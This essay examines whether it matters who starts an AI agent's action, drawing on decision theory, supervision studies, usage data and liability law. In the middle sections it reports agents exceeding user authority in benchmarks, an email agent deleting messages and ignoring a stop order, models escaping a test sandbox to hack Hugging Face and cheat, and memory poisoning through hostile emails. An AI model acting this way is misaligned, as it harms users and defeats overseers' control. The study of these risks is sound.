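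Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose that the invoice agent is considering a payment, and that the results have these values for the firm:

| Option | If the firm wants the payment | If the firm doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 1 | 0 |
| **Ask** | 0.8 | 0.7 |
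| **Wait** | 0.4 | 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative. Asking about a payment that the firm wants is slightly worse than just making it, because someone has to stop and answer. Asking about an unwanted payment is a nuisance, but much better than making it. If *p* is the probability that the firm wants the payment, the expected utilities are:

- **Act:** 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- **Ask:** 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.1*p*
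- **Wait:** 0.4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

Asking is better than waiting when 0.7 + 0.1*p* is greater than 1 − 0.6*p*, or when *p* is above 0.43. Acting is better than asking when *p* is greater than 0.7 + 0.1*p*, or when *p* is above 0.78. Even if the agent's estimate of *p* rises smoothly from 0 to 1, its behaviour therefore changes abruptly at two points, first from waiting to asking and then from asking to acting.

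The cut-offs depend on the stakes. If an unwanted payment is worth −5 to the firm instead of 0, the expected utility of acting becomes *p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 5. The agent should now act only when *p* is above 0.97. It still starts asking at 0.43, because the cost of an unwanted payment doesn't affect the choice between asking and waiting.

| Probability that the firm wants the payment | Best option if an unwanted payment is worth 0 | Best option if an unwanted payment is worth −5 |
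|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.60 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.90 | Act | Ask |
| 0.98 | Act | Act |

On the scale view, a small change in the estimate or the stakes can cause a sharp change in behaviour, such as an agent paying instead of asking. Who started the run is not a factor in the rule.

Who starts an action can still affect *p*, because a request is strong evidence of what the firm wants. Suppose an employee's request for a payment puts *p* at 0.98, while an agent that has only read some old emails estimates 0.90. If an unwanted payment is worth 0, the agent should pay in both cases. If it is worth −5, the agent should make the requested payment and ask about the other. A standing instruction probably falls between the two, and becomes weaker evidence as the firm's circumstances change.

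The value of asking can change too. An employee who has just started a run is likely to be available for a question, but at 3:00 in the morning nobody may answer until it is too late to be useful. If that reduces the value of asking about a wanted payment from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected utility of asking becomes 0.7 − 0.2*p*. If an unwanted payment is worth 0, asking is never the best option, so the agent waits until *p* reaches 0.625 and acts above that. If an unwanted payment is worth −5, the agent still asks when *p* is between 0.75 and 0.92. In this example, when no person is present, the agent stops asking about low-stakes payments but still asks about some of the more serious ones.

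This gives a defender of the threshold a practical argument. Unprompted runs are more likely to happen when the evidence of what someone wants is weaker and when asking is less useful. But a firm can counteract the first tendency by keeping its instructions up to date, and the second by scheduling the agent for office hours. The second problem also arises in prompted runs, when an employee starts a long run and goes home.

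Horvitz's rule also has limits that matter to a regulator. The values in the table are the firm's, so delaying money owed to a small supplier could count as a good result. And the rule works only if the estimate of *p* is accurate. A language model may not calculate this probability before it requests a tool, and if it does, it may be overconfident. Suppose the agent estimates 0.98 for payments that the firm wants only 80% of the time. If an unwanted payment is worth −5, the agent will go ahead, with an average result of −0.2, although asking would have been worth 0.78. A fixed approval step avoids this problem, because a Dot that needs its owner's approval to request a refund must wait however confident the model is.

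## Whether supervision and harm change at a particular point

An approval step protects a firm only if the person approving can still recognise a mistake. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have worried about this for decades, because people who hand a task to a reliable machine tend to stop monitoring it closely. If attention dropped suddenly at some point between manual work and full automation, regulators would have a good reason to set a threshold there.

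### When the machine starts to choose

A 2014 meta-analysis examined this problem across 18 experiments on tasks such as flying, air traffic control and running an industrial process. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers used Parasuraman and colleagues' division of a task into four parts, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and counted a system as more automated if it did more of one part or took on a later one. They expected more automation to help people while it worked and leave them worse off when it failed, a pattern called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees have further to fall.

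Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is −1 if people recovered less well from a failure at every step up in automation, and 0 if automation made no detectable difference.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
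|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the results varied between experiments. In five of the nine experiments on recovery, it got worse with more automation. Among the eleven on awareness, more automation reduced awareness in five, had no effect in four and improved it in two.

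The researchers then looked separately at six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. In these, the correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with recovery was −0.90. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine chooses the action. They attribute this to people losing track of what is going on when they only watch instead of choosing actions themselves.

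This is the best evidence that supervision changes at a particular point, but it is weaker than the −0.90 correlation implies. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main results, while looking for possible explanations. The individual results also suggest that only two of the six experiments measured recovery, with correlations of −0.82 and −1.

A more basic problem is that tau measures how consistently something gets worse, not how much worse it gets. Tau is −1 whether operators take a second longer or a minute longer to recover at each step up in automation. The figure therefore shows that recovery declined more consistently across this boundary, but not whether it dropped sharply. The researchers also found no safe zone below the boundary. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, as the scale view would predict, though the risk may rise faster in the middle.

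If the boundary is real, it falls between invoice set-ups B and C, not at the trigger. In A and B, an employee decides to make a particular payment, and the software reads the invoice or fills in the details. In C, an employee starts the agent, but the agent works through the month's invoices and chooses each payment itself, as it also does in D, E and F, which start without being asked. D falls on the same side as C even though a person approves every payment. An approver who only says yes or no to the agent's choices no longer chooses the payments, which seems to be the part of the job that keeps people alert.

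### From the cockpit to the accounts department

These results apply only partly to AI agents. In the recovery experiments, "failure" meant that the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. If an invoice agent stops, the firm probably has days to sort things out. An agent that keeps running and pays the wrong account is a greater risk. The awareness results, though weaker, are closer to that case because they include errors in which people followed bad advice or missed a problem that the automation hadn't flagged. The people in these experiments were also at their controls when something went wrong, whereas an email can start an invoice agent when nobody is at work.

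Some specialists doubt that such experiments predict much even about control rooms. In a reply to David Kaber, who had collected complaints about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning had reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They regard simple and complex technologies as different in kind, because complex systems behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and on their view a finding about students in a simulator may not hold for a power station. There is even less reason to expect it to hold for a firm's accounts.

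Research on driving is more relevant to unprompted agents, because it concerns what people do when a machine lets them look away. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, describes highly automated driving as "markedly different" from driving with adaptive cruise control, which manages only the car's speed and distance from the car ahead. Drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road, while those in a highly automated car can do something else. Drivers who took up other tasks became less aware of the situation with either system, so the systems differ mainly in how far they free drivers to take up those tasks. For partly automated cars, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in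 glances away from the road.

This is a better argument for the threshold view than the control-room experiments, because when an email triggers a run, nobody at the firm has to be watching. But someone who requests a run doesn't have to watch it either, so how much the trigger matters depends on how closely people follow the runs they request.

### How closely people watch their agents

Anthropic published evidence on this in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The study used interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see each tool call only in isolation. To protect privacy, the company had Claude classify the data instead of letting staff read it.

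Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted, and that figure hardly changed. But the longest one in a thousand of these turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before falling slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product all contributed, along with the models' abilities.

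People also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and new users may approve more because the product requires it until they change a setting.

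These curves are averages over many people, and an average can rise smoothly even if every individual changes abruptly, so they support the scale view less than they seem to. A user who turns on the full auto-approval setting goes from approving actions to approving none, but if thousands of users do this on different days, the average rises smoothly. The data therefore fit gradually growing trust, a sharp change in each person's supervision, or both.

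The interruption figures are also limited, because an interruption shows that somebody was watching, but the lack of one doesn't show whether anybody was. And because the figures cover only interactive sessions, they can't show how people supervise a run that starts by itself. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, and to ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. People may not be in that position when an agent starts at 3:00 in the morning.

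About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. About 0.8% seemed irreversible, or roughly 8,000 calls in this sample. The 73% figure is probably too high, because when Anthropic checked by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, for example when an agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

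Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a system's health during "heartbeat" runs, which start at regular intervals | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
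| Retrieving patients' medical records for a user | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The heartbeat runs start themselves and have almost the lowest possible risk, while an agent that fetches medical records on request is riskier, as supporters of the wrong-measure view would expect. But the scores describe the jobs that people had given to unprompted agents by early 2026. If firms let agents start by themselves only when they can do little damage, self-starting agents will look safe until firms become less careful. Anthropic also treats the scores as rough comparisons between actions rather than precise measurements, and it couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

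### Running out of attention

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. Claude therefore worked for longer stretches without supervision when users handed over more of the planning, even though a person had started every session. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity".

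By autumn, Anthropic's staff had more agents than they could follow. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. The six-to-one ratio excludes fully autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input.

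Anthropic is an unusual company, and most offices are probably far from this point, but its experience shows how an employee's request can lose its value as a safeguard. An employee probably remembers the purpose of a single daily run, but may give each of forty runs little more attention than one started by a timer. Product changes are also reducing how often agents have to wait for permission. In May 2026, Anthropic extended Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces requests for permission with background safety checks, to a cheaper subscription plan. The February figures on approval may therefore already understate how often agents act without it.

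### Going beyond a request

Even when nobody is watching, a person's request might still limit harm if agents reliably did what the person asked and no more. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instruction and turned them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and finance.

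Each task has a written instruction, a definition of what counts as completing it, and a list of actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it also exceeds its authority by using the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code.

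In the test environment, the agent could always finish the task within its authority, but no access control stopped it from exceeding that authority. A simulated user answered questions, but only if the agent asked. The team ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three different agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates for individual combinations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authority in 97.

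Zhang and colleagues stretch their evidence when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go too far in one of them. They built their test tasks from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so the rate for ordinary work could be much lower. But the judge looked only for the oversteps listed for each task, so the figure would miss any others.

Every one of these runs began with a person's instruction, so the study can't compare requested runs with unprompted ones. It does show that a specific request doesn't reliably keep an agent within its limits. More reasoning effort barely changed the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Overstepping was about as common when it would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance.

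Another result matters more for agents that start by themselves. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included vague instructions and old ones that still seemed to apply after circumstances had changed. Standing instructions are prone to both problems. The £500 rule in set-up E, for example, may outlast the supplier contracts it was written for. But the benchmark's runs lasted only about five minutes, so they can't show whether the problem grows over months.

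Second, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The study doesn't establish that asking caused the difference, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask and the runs with questions may have differed in other ways. The link did remain after the team adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the area of life. If asking did cause the difference, an agent that runs while everyone is asleep lacks a useful protection. The simulated user was also more helpful than most real users, because it always replied and refused every overstep that an agent proposed.

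SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes similar results from a benchmark for coding agents by Yubin Qu of Griffith University and colleagues. In their opening example, an agent given a harmless request to clean up some files deletes everything it finds, including the only copy of a file of login credentials.

### Who started the runs that went wrong

The best-known accident of early 2026 followed the same pattern. On 23 February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. According to SmarterArticles, she told it, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the program seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the emails to fit the model's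 limited working memory. The agent began deleting messages and continued after Yue told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to halt it.

Yue had started the run, given a clear limit and noticed the problem while it was happening, so neither a missing request nor a missing supervisor explains the accident. The requirement for her approval existed only as a sentence in the model's input. If the mail program had refused to delete anything until she confirmed, losing that sentence would have done little harm. The same control would have protected her if a timer had started the run.

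The most serious incidents happened in tests. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 news analysis, reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to cheat on the test. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents, mistakenly given internet access, had also hacked companies during tests.

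People started these tests and gave the agents their tasks, so the break-in at Hugging Face was human-initiated by the definition. That label is not very informative, because nobody at OpenAI asked for a break-in. The agents went wrong partway through a run that people had requested. If "AI-initiated" included any step beyond the request, it would fit all of these incidents, but it would no longer describe what triggered the action. It would mean roughly what Zhang and colleagues mean by exceeding authority, and it would apply to both prompted and unprompted agents.

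The International Bar Association reports that Anthropic responded by pausing training in late July and building a tool that scans a model's actions as it works and blocks apparent attempts to escape. The tool doesn't depend on who started the run either.

### How much the incidents prove

In all of these incidents, a person assigned the task, which counts against the idea that starting unasked is the decisive danger. But this evidence is weak if almost every run began with a request, because almost every accident would then begin with one too, even if unprompted runs were far more dangerous.

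Suppose that a person starts a share *s* of all runs, and that an unprompted run is *r* times as likely as a requested one to cause a serious incident. The share of incidents that come from requested runs is then

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

The inbox deletion and one incident each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta make four incidents. If they were independent, the chance that all four came from requested runs would be this share raised to the fourth power.

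| Share of runs that a person starts | Chance if both kinds of run are equally risky | Chance if unprompted runs are five times as risky |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 39% |
| 50% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |

The shares and the risk multiple are only illustrative. In the top row, the pattern is about twice as likely if both kinds of run are equally risky as it is if their risks differ by that multiple, which is weak evidence that the risks are equal. In the bottom row, it is about 80 times as likely, which would be very strong evidence.

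The top row is probably closer to conditions in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, which look for work in the background, appeared in September and October, after all four incidents. But scheduled and automated runs were already common among programmers, and Anthropic's usage reports don't give their share. The four incidents also weren't independent. Three came from companies testing their own models, and two of those companies reported theirs only after OpenAI had. The 44 cases behind the authority benchmark don't help, because Zhang and colleagues included only cases in which a user had assigned a task.

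The incidents therefore show that a request is not enough to make an agent safe, but they don't show that unprompted agents are as safe as prompted ones. Records from 2027 will be a much better test of that.

### Changing only the trigger

An experiment could avoid the problem of counting runs. Researchers would give the same agent the same instruction, data and permissions in every run. A person would start half the runs and a timer would start the rest, so any difference in the results would come from the trigger.

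The nearest comparison comes from security research on personal agents that keep notes between sessions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a hostile email could plant a false memory in such an agent without its owner noticing. They ran the same cases both with a user asking the agent to process the email and with a scheduler starting the run. The attack succeeded unnoticed more often with the scheduler on all six models.

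The separate measurements suggest a narrower conclusion than a threshold at the trigger. The false memory influenced the agent's later behaviour more often after scheduled runs on two models, less often on two others, and equally often on the remaining two, so the trigger had no consistent effect on whether the attack changed what the agent did. What the user could see differed more consistently. In a requested run, the agent replies to the user, and the reply may reveal that something odd has happened, whereas a scheduled run may end silently. The attack went unnoticed much less often when the researchers had users ask what the agent had checked and done.

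The two kinds of run in the experiment also used different prompts and showed the user different amounts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting unasked from the effect of working out of sight. A firm can separate them in practice by requiring an agent to report on every run, even when it finds nothing to do. These reports help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic's employees already have more to read than they can manage.

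Unprompted runs can also cause harm that appears later, when the user asks for something. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports controlled experiments on an earlier version of OpenClaw, whose unprompted "heartbeat" runs shared a memory with the user's conversations. During a heartbeat run, the agent could store ordinary misinformation from a social platform and later rely on it when handling a user's request. No attacker had to plant instructions or contact the user.

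This makes it harder to sort incidents by who started the run. Suppose that overnight the invoice agent reads and stores a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank details. The next morning, an employee asks the agent to pay that supplier, and the money goes to the wrong account. An incident log would show a payment that a person requested, although the mistake began in a run that nobody asked for. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know where the agent got the bank details, as well as who started each run.

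## Whether responsibility changes hands

When an AI agent that handles invoices pays the wrong account, someone has to answer for the lost money. If an employee asked for the payment, the employee and the firm are the obvious candidates. But if an incoming email triggered the agent and the agent chose to pay, no employee made the decision, so responsibility may seem to have passed to the software or to nobody.

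### The responsibility gap

The argument that nobody may be responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is unfair when the machine learns:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it to foresee it.
2. Nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do, because its behaviour depends partly on what it learns in use.
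3. When such a machine causes harm, its makers and operators may therefore not deserve the blame.

Society must then give up these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to a hypothetical autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer ordered the mission but didn't choose this target. The weapon can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that none of them could fairly be held responsible, and that using such weapons is unethical because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

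In Sparrow's example, an officer sends the weapon into battle, so a human starts the run. The responsibility gap arises because the weapon chooses the target. Matthias's argument doesn't depend on the trigger either. Neither the employee who asks the agent in set-up C to pay the month's invoices nor the person who wrote the £500 rule in set-up E can predict which invoice the agent will misread, so if there is a gap, it exists in both set-ups.

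The argument depends on machines adapting and learning, which makes them hard to predict. Some versions also mention initiation. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* describes legal scholars who worry about machines that can "initiate action", adapt to new circumstances and learn from experience. But a thermostat also initiates action, and nobody thinks this relieves its owner of responsibility for what it does.

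The second step of Matthias's argument is also less damaging than it looks, because people can often foresee how many mistakes a machine will make without knowing which ones. Suppose an invoice agent makes 1,000 payments a year and sends one in 500 to the wrong account. The firm should expect about two mistakes a year, and if mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or 86%. A firm that knows this and uses the agent anyway has chosen to accept those mistakes, so it can't call them unforeseeable. This reply is weaker for a new kind of failure that no test has revealed.

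### Three replies

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. On this view, superiors can be responsible for what happens because they are in command, even if they don't make every choice. An employee who requests a run is in command of the invoice agent, but so is a manager who leaves it running when they could switch it off.

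This reply works only if someone is in command. In C, there is always an employee who asked for the payments. In E, the author of the £500 rule may have left the firm without anyone taking over the agent. The firm can still be responsible for that neglect, but a supplier who wants an explanation may find nobody who can give one. The trigger can therefore affect how easily people can find a responsible individual, and a firm can solve this problem by naming an owner for each agent.

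Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can include new technologies. Besides assigning blame, people demand explanations and correct bad behaviour, and they can do versions of both with a machine. This reasonably describes how a firm might deal with its agent, but correcting the agent doesn't repay a supplier who has lost money.

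Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain exactly when one occurs and why it would be so bad. A freak storm can destroy a house without anyone deserving blame, and insurance can still pay for the repairs. Similar insurance could cover a mistaken payment, but most people would probably want more than compensation after the deaths in Sparrow's example.

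None of these replies depends on who started the action. Himmelreich's comes closest, because a request is clear evidence that someone was in command.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The law often decides who must bear a cost without deciding who deserves blame. Since before 2000, US contract law has covered software that starts transactions on its own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, treats starting and responding alike in its definition of an "electronic agent". The term covers a program or other automated means used independently to "initiate an action or respond" to electronic records or performances, without review or action by an individual.

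Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters' official comments explain that such a program is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts when the information it receives falls within preset limits, and the supplier's computer accepts the order. Both companies are bound by the transaction even though nobody at either company requested it specifically.

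Suppose the agent in set-up F, which decides for itself how to keep the supplier accounts in order, accepts a supplier's offer of lower prices in return for a two-year commitment. The firm can't escape the contract just because none of its staff saw the offer. It might have other defences, since the ordinary law of mistake still applies. The Act also lets an individual undo certain errors made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct them. This rule helps a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but not a firm whose own agent misreads an offer.

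The drafters assumed that a program could operate only within its preset programming. Their comments recognise that AI might one day act autonomously rather than automatically, and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A defender of the threshold could argue that AI now does so, but the drafters' distinction concerns how much the program decides for itself. It would therefore separate F from the carmaker's computer, even though both start without a request.

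### Why an agent is not quite an employee

Contract law doesn't settle who pays when an agent harms a stranger. The law on employees offers a possible model. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was not at fault. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu traces the limit of this rule to *Joel v. Morison*, an English case from 1834. A master is liable for a servant who is on the master's errand, but not for one on an independent "frolic".

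Employees often start work without being asked. A clerk who pays a bill on the day it falls due is doing their job, whether or not a manager mentioned that bill. If AI agents are comparable to employees in this respect, a firm that deploys an agent should be responsible for what the agent does within its designed parameters, no matter what started the run.

But designed parameters are narrower than the scope of employment. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus against his employer's express orders. The company was still liable because he did it in the course of driving its bus. If a deployer were liable only for acts within the designed parameters, it would escape liability whenever its agent broke a limit. For example, a firm that told its agent to pay no more than £500 would not be liable for a payment of £5,000, even though the victim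 would need protection most in such cases. The employment rule supports a broader principle, that the firm is liable for how the agent does its job, including in ways the firm has forbidden.

The idea of a frolic is also hard to apply to software. In the US, an employee is outside the scope of employment during an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An agent has no private purposes of that sort. Wu treats software as an instrument of the people who use it, so only the company behind the agent can be on a frolic. This is awkward when the agent's behaviour serves nobody. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, although OpenAI had no use for a break-in. A human employee who did the same might be on a frolic, but it would be strange to excuse OpenAI because its software did something that didn't serve the company.

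An employer's liability usually requires the employee to have committed a wrong, such as driving carelessly. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so a court would have to ask how a careful person would have acted in the agent's place, or look for carelessness by the firm itself. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit may also make a clerk more careful, but an agent has no job or savings to lose. A clerk's habits are rarely shaped by another company, whereas an invoice agent's behaviour depends on both the firm that wrote the standing instruction and the company that trained the model, and each could blame the other.

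Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes a wider view of agency law, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt, who also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, uses it together with economic theory to identify three problems:

- **Information asymmetry:** the agent may have information that the person it acts for lacks.
- **Discretionary authority:** instructions can't cover every case, so the agent has to make choices.
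- **Loyalty:** the agent may not act in that person's interests.

Kolt argues that the usual remedies may not work well. Pay and penalties may not influence software the way they influence people, and monitoring is difficult when decisions are fast, numerous and hard to interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and establish who is liable for them. All three problems can arise in a run that a person requested. They are probably worse in F than in C, because F's instruction leaves more to the agent's discretion and the manager may not know when the agent is working.

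### Failing to take care

Regulators can also avoid the comparison with employees by asking whether the company took enough care. In October 2026, Richard Nevinson, director of technology regulation at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had already stated in a January report that organisations remain responsible for data protection in any agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate".

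In the same report, *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO recognises the difficulty that troubled Matthias. It observes that what a user wants becomes harder to specify fully as an agent gains agency and its environment becomes less predictable. The ICO treats this unpredictability as a risk that the operator has to manage, while Matthias would treat it as a reason to excuse the operator.

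Nevinson's statement is not a finding against anyone. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, points out that the ICO had only made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents, and had found no breach and imposed no penalties. The ICO also acknowledged that current training methods make some parts of UK data protection law technically difficult to comply with, and it opened a six-week call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code on agents.

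US states have been more confrontational about the break-in at Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that blames inadequate safeguards and oversight. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and California later sued. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). If California can prove this, Matthias's gap doesn't arise, because OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and prevented it. But OpenAI may still be able to show that this particular behaviour was new.

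A rule about care doesn't need to mention the trigger, but the trigger can affect how much care is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm.

The invoice agent, for example, misdirects two payments a year. If each mistake costs £300 on average, the expected loss is £600 a year. Suppose an automatic check of bank details would cost £200 a year and prevent almost all the mistakes. If the agent runs overnight with nobody watching, the firm would be careless not to buy the check. But if an employee starts each run, watches it and catches 80% of the mistakes in time, the expected loss falls to £120 a year, and the firm could reasonably do without the check.

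This supports the threshold view only to the extent that requests come with supervision. If the employee starts the run and goes to lunch, the expected loss returns to £600. The figures are illustrative, and the formula counts only costs that someone can put a price on.

### Whose permission does a shopping agent have?

A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity bears more directly on who started the action. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that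 covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court thought an agent's access might be illegal if the website prohibited it, even with the user's permission.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On its reasoning, the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, so the Assistant needed no permission of its own. The court did not decide that the user's permission passes to the Assistant.

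Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling sent the case back to the district court. It covers only the temporary ban and the access laws, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort (civil wrongs).

The result might be different for an agent that acts unasked. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's observation that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The Assistant also works through a browser on the user's computer, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. OpenAI's Dots, by contrast, have their own cloud computers and can look for useful work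 in the background.

When a Dot asks to claim a refund on a television that has dropped in price, the owner's approval covers the claim but not the earlier work of finding the new price. If the Dot found the new price by visiting the shop's website, it did so before the owner knew there was anything to approve.

Wu argues that the location of the software is a poor test, because more agents are moving to their providers' servers. Wu would ask instead whose errand the agent is running. Courts would presume that an agent on a user's errand has that user's authorisation, unless the website could show that the provider was using the visit for its own purposes. The two tests can lead to different results for unprompted agents.

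| What the agent does | Who accesses the shop, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning? | Whose errand is it, on Wu's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys batteries on request, through the user's own browser | The user | The user's |
| Buys batteries through the user's own browser whenever a timer shows that they are due, under a standing instruction | Probably the user, who gave the direction earlier | The user's |
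| Does the same from the provider's cloud computer | Unclear: the court left open cases where the provider has more control | The user's |
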